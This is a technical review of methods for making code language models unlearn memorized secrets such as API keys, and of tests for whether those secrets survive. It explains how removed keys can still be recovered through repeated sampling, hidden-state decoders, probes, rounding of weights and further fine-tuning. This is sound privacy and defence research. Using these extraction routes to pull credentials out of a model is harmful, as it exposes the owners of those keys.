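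NPO slows down as a key's probability falls relative to its starting value, but a key is safe only when its probability is near chance. For a 128-bit key that the model originally produced almost every time, β = 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.4 when the key's probability has fallen to one in a million, and about 0.02 when it has fallen to 2⁻⁶⁴. With β = 1, the multiplier is about two millionths at one in a million, so the retain term could easily outweigh it and leave the key with only about 20 bits of protection. How far the probability falls depends on β, the retain term and the number of steps, none of which is set according to the chance probability.

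### Unlearning only some of the tokens

A key usually takes up a small part of a file, and training a model to forget the whole file can damage its knowledge of ordinary code. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports better results on TOFU and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge when unlearning focuses on the tokens that carry the unwanted facts.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) targets only the first few tokens of each sensitive passage, on the grounds that later tokens just continue the first ones. That is reasonable for a sentence about a person but risky for a key. Suppose a 128-bit key is written as 32 hexadecimal digits, each its own token. Unlearning only the first four digits leaves 65,536 (16⁴) possible beginnings. Someone who holds the weights could try each one and let the model fill in the other 28 digits from memory.

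The method in *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) has a similar weakness. It prevents a model from reproducing copyrighted text by changing one token after every five. In the paper's tests on articles of about 380 words, the longest match with the original fell from over 360 words to 4 or 5. In the 32-digit key, the same spacing would change five digits, which leaves an attacker about a million combinations to try if the model can still reproduce the rest. The method also skips tokens the model predicts with 100% probability, and a thoroughly memorized key may contain many of those. Russinovich and Salem designed it for ordinary use and accept that a motivated attacker might still get the text.

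### Finding and editing the weights

Another approach is to look for the weights that produce a memorized string and change only those. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization and got the best balance of speed, removal and preserved ability from their own method, BalancedSubnet. It learns a mask, which has an on-off switch for each weight. The mask is trained to select a small group of weights that the model needs to produce the memorized sequences, with a penalty for selecting weights that other text also depends on. The method then removes the selected weights.

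They tested it on two Pythia models, using sequences that earlier researchers had extracted. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Sequences reproduced, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.47% → 9.11% | 21.98 → 23.02 | 89 seconds |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.31% → 6.53% | 19.46 → 22.73 | 233 seconds |

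These large reductions took only a few minutes, but the larger model still reproduced about one sequence in 15. An older method called Greedy reduced that to 1.39%, but it took about ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.57. The test most similar to removing a random key used a small language model trained on passages with random changes. In that test, BalancedSubnet cut the share reproduced from 13.06% to zero with almost no increase in perplexity.

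The test counts a sequence as forgotten if the model's most likely continuation contains any mistake. That is too lenient for a key. If a model gets 31 of 32 hexadecimal digits right, the key is one of only 480 strings that differ from the model's answer in one digit, and an attacker can try them all. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which compares its own editing method with BalancedSubnet, also counts near matches for this reason.

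*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tested an edit to the model GPT-J 6B on email addresses and phone numbers, which are more like keys. Its three main attacks extracted between 353 and 537 email addresses and between 99 and 161 phone numbers from the unedited model. After the edit, the same attacks extracted no email addresses and at most one phone number.

An edit can stop a model from outputting a string without changing the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training models so that invented people's details could alter only certain weights. They then unlearned some of the details and scored how well each method's changes singled out those weights. A score of 0.5 means the changes had no relation to where the details were stored, and 1 means a perfect match.

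SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the location of the weights to change, but its location score was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for that method. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are designed to find the right weights, did no better than SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues did not test BalancedSubnet, and they acknowledge that an ordinary model may store a memory across many more weights. Their result is still good evidence that a method can suppress a string without finding where the model stores it, which may help explain why further training can bring removed strings back.

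### CodeEraser

Chu and colleagues designed CodeEraser for secrets in code. A scanner first marks the sensitive strings in each training sample. Let s be the marked strings, c the surrounding code with placeholders where the secrets were, and r some retained code. The method minimizes

log p(s) − γ log p(c) + λ × [α KL(r) − KL(s)],

where KL(r) and KL(s) are the divergences between the original model's predictions and the new model's on the retained code and on the secrets.

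The first part is gradient ascent on the secret. The second is ordinary training on the code around it, so that the model can still write a configuration file but learns to put a placeholder where the password was. The bracketed part pushes the model's predictions for the secret away from the original ones while keeping its predictions for other code close to them. In the main experiments, γ was 0.5, α was 1 and λ was 0.1. The program alternates between samples to forget and samples to retain because the opposing goals can otherwise make training unstable.

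The main measure of success is token accuracy, the share of a secret's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Chu and colleagues also used three measures of how many short runs of tokens the model reproduced. They unlearned 32 samples at a time from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Token accuracy afterwards | Average reduction in memorization | Coding performance kept |
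|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.15% | 83.55% | 71.44% |
| Gradient ascent with KL terms | 16.63% | 89.16% | 85.83% |
| CodeEraser | 8.49% | 93.89% | 99.99% |

Coding performance is the average change in scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. CodeEraser took about 47 seconds per sample, or 25 minutes for a group of 32. The comparison strongly supports aiming the ascent at the secret alone, since gradient ascent on whole samples removed less and reduced the model's coding performance by more than a quarter.

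The 93.89% figure comes from samples that contained email and IP addresses as well as keys, so it is not specific to keys. In a separate test, Chu and colleagues removed only API and SSH keys from the older model CodeParrot and found that its coding scores rose slightly. They suggest that keys are outliers that interfere with the model's coding. But CodeParrot solved only about 4% of the problems on its first attempt, so a few lucky answers could produce such a rise. Chu and colleagues also did not report how thoroughly the keys were removed in this test.

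### A threshold that is too easy for a key

Chu and colleagues decide whether a secret is forgotten using their threshold for memorization, which is the model's average score on unseen code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this is a token accuracy of 40.99%, measured on two collections of short programming problems. A model can guess many tokens of unseen code because code is full of brackets, common words and repeated names, but it can't do this for a random key. If each token is one hexadecimal digit, a model that never saw the key would guess about one token in 16 correctly, or 6%.

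Suppose the model still predicts 40% of the tokens in a 128-bit key. The key would pass, but an attacker who knew which predictions were right would have only the other 60% to guess, or roughly 77 bits. An attacker who couldn't tell the right predictions from the wrong ones would face about 2¹⁰³ candidates. Even 77 bits are far too many to guess by trying strings on a service, because a billion attempts would have less than a 1 in 100 trillion chance of success. A weaker secret is in more danger, because a 40-bit password that lost the same share of its randomness would have only 24 bits left, or about 17 million possibilities.

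CodeEraser's average of 8.49% is far below the threshold and not much above chance for hexadecimal digits. It may be too low for the email addresses in the group, because any model could guess an ending such as ".com". But on CodeGen-350M, the method passed with a token accuracy of 45.13%, where the threshold was 48.79%.

Token accuracy also considers only the model's first choice. If each correct digit of the key were now the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.4, token accuracy would be zero, but the probability of the whole key would be 0.4³², equivalent to about 42 random bits instead of 128. Ranking the key's full probability against those of random strings in the same format would reveal this.

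### One key in a group of 32

Averaging the scores over a group can hide a key that the model still remembers. With a threshold of 40.99%, 13 of 32 keys could remain intact if the model got every token of the others wrong. Even an average of 8.49% could include two intact keys.

Less extreme versions of this happen. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, used gradient ascent to remove 32 memorized passages from GPT-Neo 1.3B until the model's average token accuracy on them met the standard for unseen text, about 33%. Accuracy was still above 60% on five passages and had fallen below 10% on eight.

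Their remedy applies gradient ascent only to passages still above a chosen limit and rechecks every passage after each round. They then counted how many of 16 passages scored outside the range from 15 to 60%. They included scores below 15% because suppressing a passage too strongly can also help an attacker identify it. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average count fell from 7.0 with ordinary gradient ascent to 0.8, and the running time rose from 22 to 30 minutes.

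Checking each string separately is the right approach for credentials, since one working key may be all an attacker needs. But Bărbulescu and Triantafillou chose their range for ordinary text. A hexadecimal key that the model had never seen would usually score below 15%, so a company would have to set its range by scoring random strings in the key's format.

### What the methods offer a key's owner

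These methods take little enough computing that a company can use them as soon as someone reports a leak. Chu and colleagues estimate that the alternatives, such as retraining on deduplicated data, would take hundreds of days on a single GPU. A company can also train against a key without first finding every copy in its data, a step the certified methods require. However, a model trained to suppress the key after one piece of text may still produce it after another.

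Unlearning methods are better suited to removing a handful of reported keys than to a general clean-up. CodeEraser preserved CodeParrot's coding performance when it removed up to 128 samples together, but performance dropped at 256 and 512. At 47 seconds each, removing the 543,699 working credentials that Truffle Security found in The Stack v3 would take nearly 300 days of computing, even if the model's performance held up.

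There is strong evidence that these methods reduce accidental disclosure. After CodeEraser is applied, a programmer who asks for a configuration file is much less likely to receive someone else's key. However, none of the methods provides an ε or δ, so the owner has no guaranteed limit on what a determined attacker could recover from the weights. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) changes what selected neurons contribute to the model's output. Its stated aim is to stop a known continuation from following a known prompt, "without claiming removal of the underlying information".

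## How much of a key survives unlearning, and does further training bring it back?

A model can stop producing a key in ordinary use while its weights still contain much of what someone needs to recover it. Residual extractability is the extent to which removed content can still be recovered. Any user can try to recover a key by asking for more answers, and someone who holds the weights can also read the model's internal signals, round its weights or train it further. Most experiments on these attacks used models that had unlearned facts about people or passages of news, and only a few used models that had unlearned random strings, so much of the evidence about keys is indirect.

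### Asking the same question many times

Tests of unlearning usually look at the model's single most likely answer. Most deployed chatbots sample their answers instead, and users can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore scored the worst of several sampled answers. If S₁ to S_k are scores between 0 and 1 for how much each of k answers reveals, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

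where E is the average over the random sampling. When the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. With a leak rate of 1% per answer, it is 15% for 16 answers, 47% for 64 and 72% for 128.

The researchers estimated leak@k by drawing 200 responses to each question and calculating the share of all possible groups of k responses that contained a leak. They tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. They used a second model to check whether each response revealed the correct answer.

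| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The retrained model in the last row never saw these authors, so its correct answers must be guesses, yet it still produced 62.2% of the answers within 128 tries. Many of the questions, such as what field an author's books are about, have few plausible answers. In a similar test on news articles, the retrained model correctly gave 669 as the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 points above this guessing rate of 62.2%, and BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below it.

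A model that never saw a random 128-bit key would produce it in at least one of 128 answers with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, so a single verbatim leak is strong evidence that the model retained the key. The absence of a leak is much weaker evidence that the key is gone. If a key has a one in a million chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears in at least one of 128 answers (its leak@128) is about 0.01%. A tester would almost certainly miss it, but the key has only about 20 bits of protection left.

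Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, using the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, sampling more answers hardly increased leakage when p was 0.2, but increased it sharply when p was 1. A provider could therefore reduce leaks by fixing a low p, but like an output filter, this wouldn't stop anyone who has the weights.

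A higher p lets the program pick tokens that unlearning has made less likely but not impossible. In one example from the paper, once the program sampled the first token of a removed answer, the model assigned high probability to the rest. Methods that unlearn only the first few tokens of a key carry the same risk.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed a remedy called RULE, which samples answers from the unlearned model, adds any leaked answers to the forget set, and unlearns again. On TOFU, this reduced leak@128 to 4.1%, far below the retrained model's 62.2%. RULE had evidently trained the model to avoid correct answers that it would otherwise have guessed. RULE did less well on news articles, where its word-overlap score for 16 answers was 0.50, compared with 0.87 before unlearning and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO. RULE also depends on leaks appearing in its samples, so it would probably miss a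 key that appears once in a million answers.

### Information that never reaches the output

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The final step turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unlearning can accidentally alter the final step so that some feature of the hidden state raises every score equally. The feature then stops affecting the output but remains in the hidden state.

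*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much information about removed content a model's output can carry. Let ε measure how unequally a feature affects the scores of different tokens, and let V measure how much the feature varies with the removed information. Under the paper's assumptions, the output carries at most ε²V of that information. When ε = 0, the output reveals nothing through that feature, however much the hidden state contains.

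They then looked for such information in real models. For each layer, they trained a decoder, which replaces the model's final step, on 80% of the removed questions and answers and tested it on the other 20%. One question from the news articles asked what year a television presenter had hosted a party. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a decoder on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. They found substantial information about removed facts with the decoders under nearly all the methods tested, although some of the decoders' correct answers could be guesses, as with leak@k.

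RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's hidden states when it processes text from the forget set. Earlier tests with simple linear classifiers had found little in those hidden states, but the new decoders recovered a great deal. Failure to read a hidden state may therefore mean only that the tool was too weak.

### Probes for a planted secret

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used strings more like keys. They trained a language model with only about 810,000 weights until it completed a planted secret with a probability of 1. They then applied five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, and training the model to say that it doesn't know. All except gradient ascent stopped the model from producing the secret, and NPO reduced the secret's probability to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

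A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on the hidden states to tell the memorized text from similar text the model hadn't memorized. It was right 100% of the time after each of the five methods. It also scored 100% on edited models that had each learned a different secret, including "XK9-42" and "R7-119".

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because each model contained only one secret, so the probe had a single memorized example to learn. Rupa and Andy accept that this design nearly guarantees a perfect score. Their better test used a model with nine secrets. They trained the probe on eight and tested it on the ninth, so it had to recognize memorization in general instead of one string. After an editing method called MEMIT reduced the model's recall from 0.978 to about 0.00008, the probe still scored 100%.

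The most convincing result came from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The researchers trained a clean model on the same opening words but with a new random continuation each time, so that it never memorized a secret. They then trained the model with the nine secrets to imitate the clean one. Its recall fell to about 0.00003, close to the clean model's, but the probe scored 92% on it and at most 66% on the clean model. Because the clean model is a proper comparison, the gap of at least 26 points is good evidence that something about the secrets remained.

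### When a failing probe is mistaken for success

A probe that learns nothing is right about half the time, so a score far below 50% can mean that the model still holds the memorized information. An auditor who takes such a score as a better removal than one near 50% can be badly wrong. Rupa and Andy show this with their own method, probe-geometry alignment, which trains the model to make memorized and comparison texts look alike in the one direction that a probe uses. They applied it to Pythia-70M, a small public language model, and then trained a new probe, which classified every held-out text wrongly in the last layer. Its accuracy was 0%, but reversing its answers gives 100%, so the information was still there with its sign flipped.

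Exposure scores can lead to the same mistake, because a key that ranks last among random strings looks perfectly removed. For a probe with accuracy a, Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of a and 1 − a.

This correction turns every score below 50% into one above 50%, so corrected scores need their own chance baseline. With only seven texts, a probe that has learned nothing averages about 66% after correction. When the researchers shuffled the labels on their Pythia-70M texts, the best corrected score across five layers reached 93% about one time in 20. Probes on the model's last layer also scored 93% after gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. The one-in-20 threshold for a single layer would be somewhat lower, but these scores still add little to the results from the nine-secret model.

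### What a trace reveals about the string

A probe gives a yes-or-no result for a text that the tester already has. That result carries at most one bit of information, and a key may contain 128 bits. In principle, an attacker might build up an unknown key one character at a time by keeping whichever character gave the text the highest familiarity score on the probe. These experiments don't show that this would work, and Rupa and Andy say that an audit would also need extraction tests to estimate the risk.

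A trace can also disappear while the string stays fully extractable. When the researchers removed the direction that their probe read in one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage over its baseline there fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The model still reproduced the memorized texts, and each token became at most about 11% less likely. A low probe score is therefore no evidence that a key can't be extracted.

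A probe trained on one kind of memorized text may not work well on another either. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on texts, mostly software licenses, that Pythia-70M had memorized during its original training. They then planted a new string by fine-tuning, and the probe did no better than chance on it. An auditor who built a probe from common texts could miss a key from a fine-tuning set.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to memorization. In two larger models, Rupa and Andy's probes could tell apart two sets of texts that the models hadn't memorized, with accuracies of roughly 70 and 80% in the middle layers. This matters when interpreting *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), which found that linear probes could still identify removed data after every major method they tried on invented authors, news articles and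 Harry Potter text. They call the information that a probe can read from the model both before and after unlearning "residual knowledge", and found that models with more of it were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the removed data. That link makes traces worth measuring for facts and prose, but it doesn't show that a trace of a random key is enough to rebuild the key.

### Rounding the weights

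Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values, so the original weights must be rounded. Unlearning often changes each weight very little to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, and rounding can cancel such small changes. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved every weight by 0.001, about nine in ten weights would round to the same value as before unlearning.

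Rupa and Andy cite *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that quantization alone can reverse unlearning. A fair test also has to check whether compression has damaged the model. The online write-up *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* covers three unlearning methods with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and checks for damage using a combined score from nine measures of general performance.

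Later papers treat quantization as a known weakness of unlearning. It is much less certain how often quantization would bring back a random key, because an attacker needs nearly every character to be right, whereas a fact can survive in approximate form. A provider can easily check by measuring the key's exposure in every compressed version it plans to release, since a low score for the full-precision model does not guarantee a low score for the others.

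### Why training on the key itself proves little

Relearning occurs when further training brings back removed content. The simplest test is to train the unlearned model on the removed text and count the steps until it can produce that text again. If the text returns quickly, it seems that it was never fully removed.

Each step of further training also teaches the model the text, so even a model that had never seen the key would learn it with enough training on it. The number of steps is therefore meaningful only in comparison with such a model. If the unlearned model needs 3 steps and the comparison model needs 50, the unlearned model probably retained something, but if both need 3, the experiment can't show whether it did.

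Rupa and Andy ran this experiment on their small model with a planted secret. After edits to different parts of the model, the secret's probability rose above 0.90 in one to three training steps. The unedited model took two steps even though it already knew the secret, so a difference of a step or two is weak evidence of how much an edit removed. They conclude that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". They may be right, but they give no count for a model that never saw the secret, so the fast return could equally show that a tiny model learns a short string quickly.

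Feng, Xu and colleagues raise this problem for the whole field in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They found that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model.

Rupa and Andy avoided the problem in their second relearning experiment by training on background text that never contained the secret. Over 50 steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a model that started from random weights, so the edited model showed no sign of recovering the secret. This is one of the few results on planted strings, and it favors unlearning, but it comes from one very small model and one kind of text.

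### Training on some removed items and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a relearning test that doesn't teach the model the answers. Under the paper's strict definition of removal, a method has removed the answer Y to a question if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer is zero, meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights.

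Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimate it as follows:

1. Collect a set of independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training part T and a held-out part V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Training on T can undo a general habit of withholding this kind of answer, but it can't teach the model the facts in V. If the model then answers questions about V much better than a model that never knew those facts, it must have retained them.

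The experiment retrained an unlearned Llama 3 8B on 628 facts (T), then tested it with multiple-choice questions on 157 held-out facts (V). The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, which were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that it ruined the model's performance on other material, accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining.

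Their fourth dataset, the closest to random keys, paired randomly generated names with random years of birth, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered up to 31.2% of the questions correctly after training on T. Since the original model can't score above 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of at least 31.2%. A rate below 35% is therefore close to what complete removal would give.

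This is encouraging for keys, but unlike the other facts, the birthdays were random and the model had learned them in a short fine-tuning run. The experiment can't separate these two possible explanations for the result. Deeb and Roger suspect the fine-tuning, because it may make shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they're right, a key from a company's fine-tuning data might be removable, while a key from the original training data could be as persistent as the dates of historical events. If randomness is the reason, the result would apply to both kinds of key.

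The test might also have missed birthdays that were still in the weights. If unlearning hides each item in its own way, training on some of them might not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger checked this by building a model with hidden knowledge. They trained the first half of the model's layers on birthdays, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and relearning raised it to 83%. So the test can recover random facts that unlearning has only hidden, at least in this artificial case. Deeb and Roger still warn that a low recovery rate doesn't guarantee removal.

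Random keys suit this test better than most facts because knowing one key reveals nothing about the others. Facts that are independent in this way can be hard to find, and the researchers had to filter one of their datasets for overlapping questions. A company that has unlearned 100 keys could train the model on 80 of them and measure the exposure of the other 20. The training would teach the model the format of the keys, but this wouldn't raise the exposure of the other 20, because the random strings they are ranked against share that format. If one of the 20 then ranked first among a million strings, the company would have strong evidence that the model had retained it. The owner of a single key could use this test only if the company had unlearned other keys at the same time.

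### Harmless training data with the same form

Users often fine-tune models on their own data without intending to recover secrets. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless data brings removed facts back. Results on an earlier benchmark had suggested that text on the same topic as the removed facts was more effective than other text, but the same-topic datasets were sometimes larger and so gave the model more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the best results, the advantage mostly disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored removed answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did.

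They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more, and tested this with the full names of invented authors from TOFU. After unlearning the names, they fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the removed questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first dataset restored no names, while fine-tuning on the second restored them within a few steps. Only the exact full name counted as a recovery, so guessing is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

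An answer such as "The author's full name is …" consists mostly of a template that many answers share, and gradient ascent suppressed this template more strongly than the name. The name therefore came back when training on other questions of the same form restored the template.

Keys also appear in templates, because configuration files tend to introduce them with the same few variable names. By this account, a programmer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on ordinary configuration files could bring back someone else's key without ever seeing it. Yoon and colleagues tested names, though, and a name is made of familiar pieces, unlike a random string. The background text in Rupa and Andy's experiment did not restore their planted secret, possibly because the text didn't share the secret's form.

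The proposed defense is to rewrite the questions to be removed in many ways before unlearning, so that they share only the names. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, no names came back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, and its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. CodeEraser should have a similar advantage, because it doesn't suppress the code around a secret.

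### Methods built to resist relearning

The 2026 paper on hidden states by Reisizadeh and colleagues also introduced PARS. During unlearning, this method repeatedly trains decoders to recover the removed text from several layers and changes the model to make them fail. In a test on news articles, the model's continuations were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched the original text. The score fell from 56.3 before unlearning to 0.9 after PARS, but brief training on a small part of the removed text raised it to 26.8. The same training raised the score of a model unlearned with NPO from 0.3 to 41.5.

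PARS was clearly the most resistant method in this comparison, but the post-attack scores overstate how much the models had retained. SimNPO reached 78.9 after the attack, well above the 56.3 of the model without unlearning, so the attack must have taught the models some of the text. PARS did little to prevent leaks under repeated sampling. On TOFU, its leak@64 was 73.7%, compared with 75.9% for NPO and 84.3% before unlearning.

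Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's held-out test, which makes their results easier to interpret. They first asked why relearning works so quickly. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in thousands of others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the hidden states in the few dominant directions and that relearning reverses those changes first. According to their approximate formula, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse in a direction with variance σ² is

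1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the calculation so that unlearning has to work through the others. It builds on existing methods, including MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the training updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions about the years of historical events. The original model scored 68.4%, and guessing would give about 25%.

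| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |

With all three techniques combined, relearning recovered very little, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.1 to 63.8. The combination also gave the smallest or nearly the smallest recovery on two sets of questions about hazardous knowledge. This is a large improvement on the recovery rates of at least 88% that Deeb and Roger found, and it suggests that unlearning can sometimes withstand further training.

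The approach might suit keys particularly well, because Xiao and colleagues associate the minor directions with information specific to individual texts, and a random key has nothing in common with other text. So far the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about facts. An accuracy of 31% is close to guessing on such a question, but it can't be used to tell whether the probability of a 128-bit string has fallen near 2⁻¹²⁸. The researchers also did not test whether quantization or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) would bring the removed facts back.

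Such a result also depends on how hard the testers tried to recover the information. RepNoise, an earlier method, adds noise to a model's hidden states to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths on a model supplied by the method's developers, and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

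## What can tests of the finished model establish?

Extracting a supposedly removed key from a model proves that the key was still there, but a failed attempt shows only that one method, at that level of effort, did not find it. A different prompt, a better probe or a longer run of further training may still succeed. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that a model that meets a benchmark's standard for forgetting may still reveal the same information in another way.

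Tests can also give conflicting results. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, cites research in which the same model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. It warns that a provider could publish only the results that look good, so it matters who chooses the tests.

### Auditing a single key

The simplest audit uses the same ranking as an exposure score. The auditor ranks the key among 999,999 random strings in the same format, from most to least likely, using the likelihood the model gives each string when prompted with the text that preceded the key in the training data. If the key ranks r-th, the p-value is r divided by a million.

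*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that limits the chance of a key ranking highly if the model never trained on it. Suppose someone drew the key at random from N possible strings, and the model never trained on it. However the model ranks the strings, only k can be in the top k places, so the key is among them with probability at most k/N. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data or retrain the model.

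The p-value is therefore the probability that a model with no knowledge of the key would rank it at least that high. A p-value of one in a million is strong evidence that the model retained the key. A p-value of 0.4 is consistent with the key being gone, but also with the key still being weakly memorized. It does not mean there is a 40% chance that the key is gone.

The random strings that a key is compared with must match it in length, alphabet, fixed prefix and any check digits. An auditor who tries several prompts and keeps the key's best score must do the same for every random string, because the extra attempts would otherwise inflate the key's relative score. The threshold must also be stricter when more keys are tested. At a threshold of 5%, an audit of the 543,699 credentials that Truffle Security found in The Stack v3 would raise about 27,000 false alarms. At one in a million, there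 would be about one false alarm for every two such audits, on average.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia ran essentially this test on the open model BLOOM-176B. Instead of keys, they used hashes, which look like random hexadecimal strings, from StackExchange posts. At a threshold of about 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Longer hashes were easier to detect because averaging over more tokens reduces the noise in the score. Some 128-digit hashes stood out strongly after only 12 occurrences, but 32-digit hashes, the length of a 128-bit key, did so only after more than 100.

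Nobody had tried to remove these hashes, so a key with two or three copies could pass the audit without any unlearning. An auditor can guard against this by running the same test on the original model. If the key ranked first before unlearning and in the middle afterwards, the method changed something. If it ranked in the middle both times, the test gives no evidence of removal.

Test results also depend on the prompt. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues tried to recover personal details from biographies they had planted. When they supplied the surrounding text and a list of candidate answers, one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was close to 100% for biographies planted 16 times. It was much lower when they supplied only the person's name. They also found that a model can memorize one detail in a document but not another, so an auditor has to test for the key itself and not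 just the file around it.

If a test shows that the model gives a 128-bit key a probability near 2⁻¹²⁸ after a certain prompt, nobody will get the key by sampling answers to that prompt. The result doesn't extend to other prompts. Che and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that recited a hidden text only in answer to one reserved prompt.

### Membership inference

Ranking a key is a special case of membership inference, in which a tester queries a model to decide whether a particular example was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers should judge such a method by how many training examples it identifies at a very low false-alarm rate, such as one in a thousand. A method can have good average accuracy without identifying any training example with confidence.

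Their own method, LiRA, uses reference models, some trained with the example and some without it. It fits a bell curve to the scores from each group and calculates which curve makes the tested model's score more likely. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that this can work on pretrained language models, but the experiments used 128 reference models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that someone auditing a single deployed model can't train reference models.

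The results may also be less reliable than early tests suggested. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that many more of LiRA's positive results were wrong when developers took standard steps against overfitting and most tested examples were not in the training data. It recommends using LiRA to rank examples by risk.

For ordinary text, the auditor of a commercial model can't calculate the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues explain why by supposing that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews and encyclopedia articles use the name. Nobody writes articles about an API key, so a model that assigns a random key a higher probability than its alternatives must have trained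 on a copy of it. The key's owner wants to know about that copy, whichever file it was in.

Researchers who train their own models can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Wei and colleagues did this with the Hubble models, using texts planted 256 times in the training data. They tried to make their largest model forget half of the texts and keep the other half. None of the three unlearning methods they tested reduced recall of the first half to that of the model that never saw them without also damaging recall of the second half. Testing only the texts meant to be forgotten would have missed this damage.

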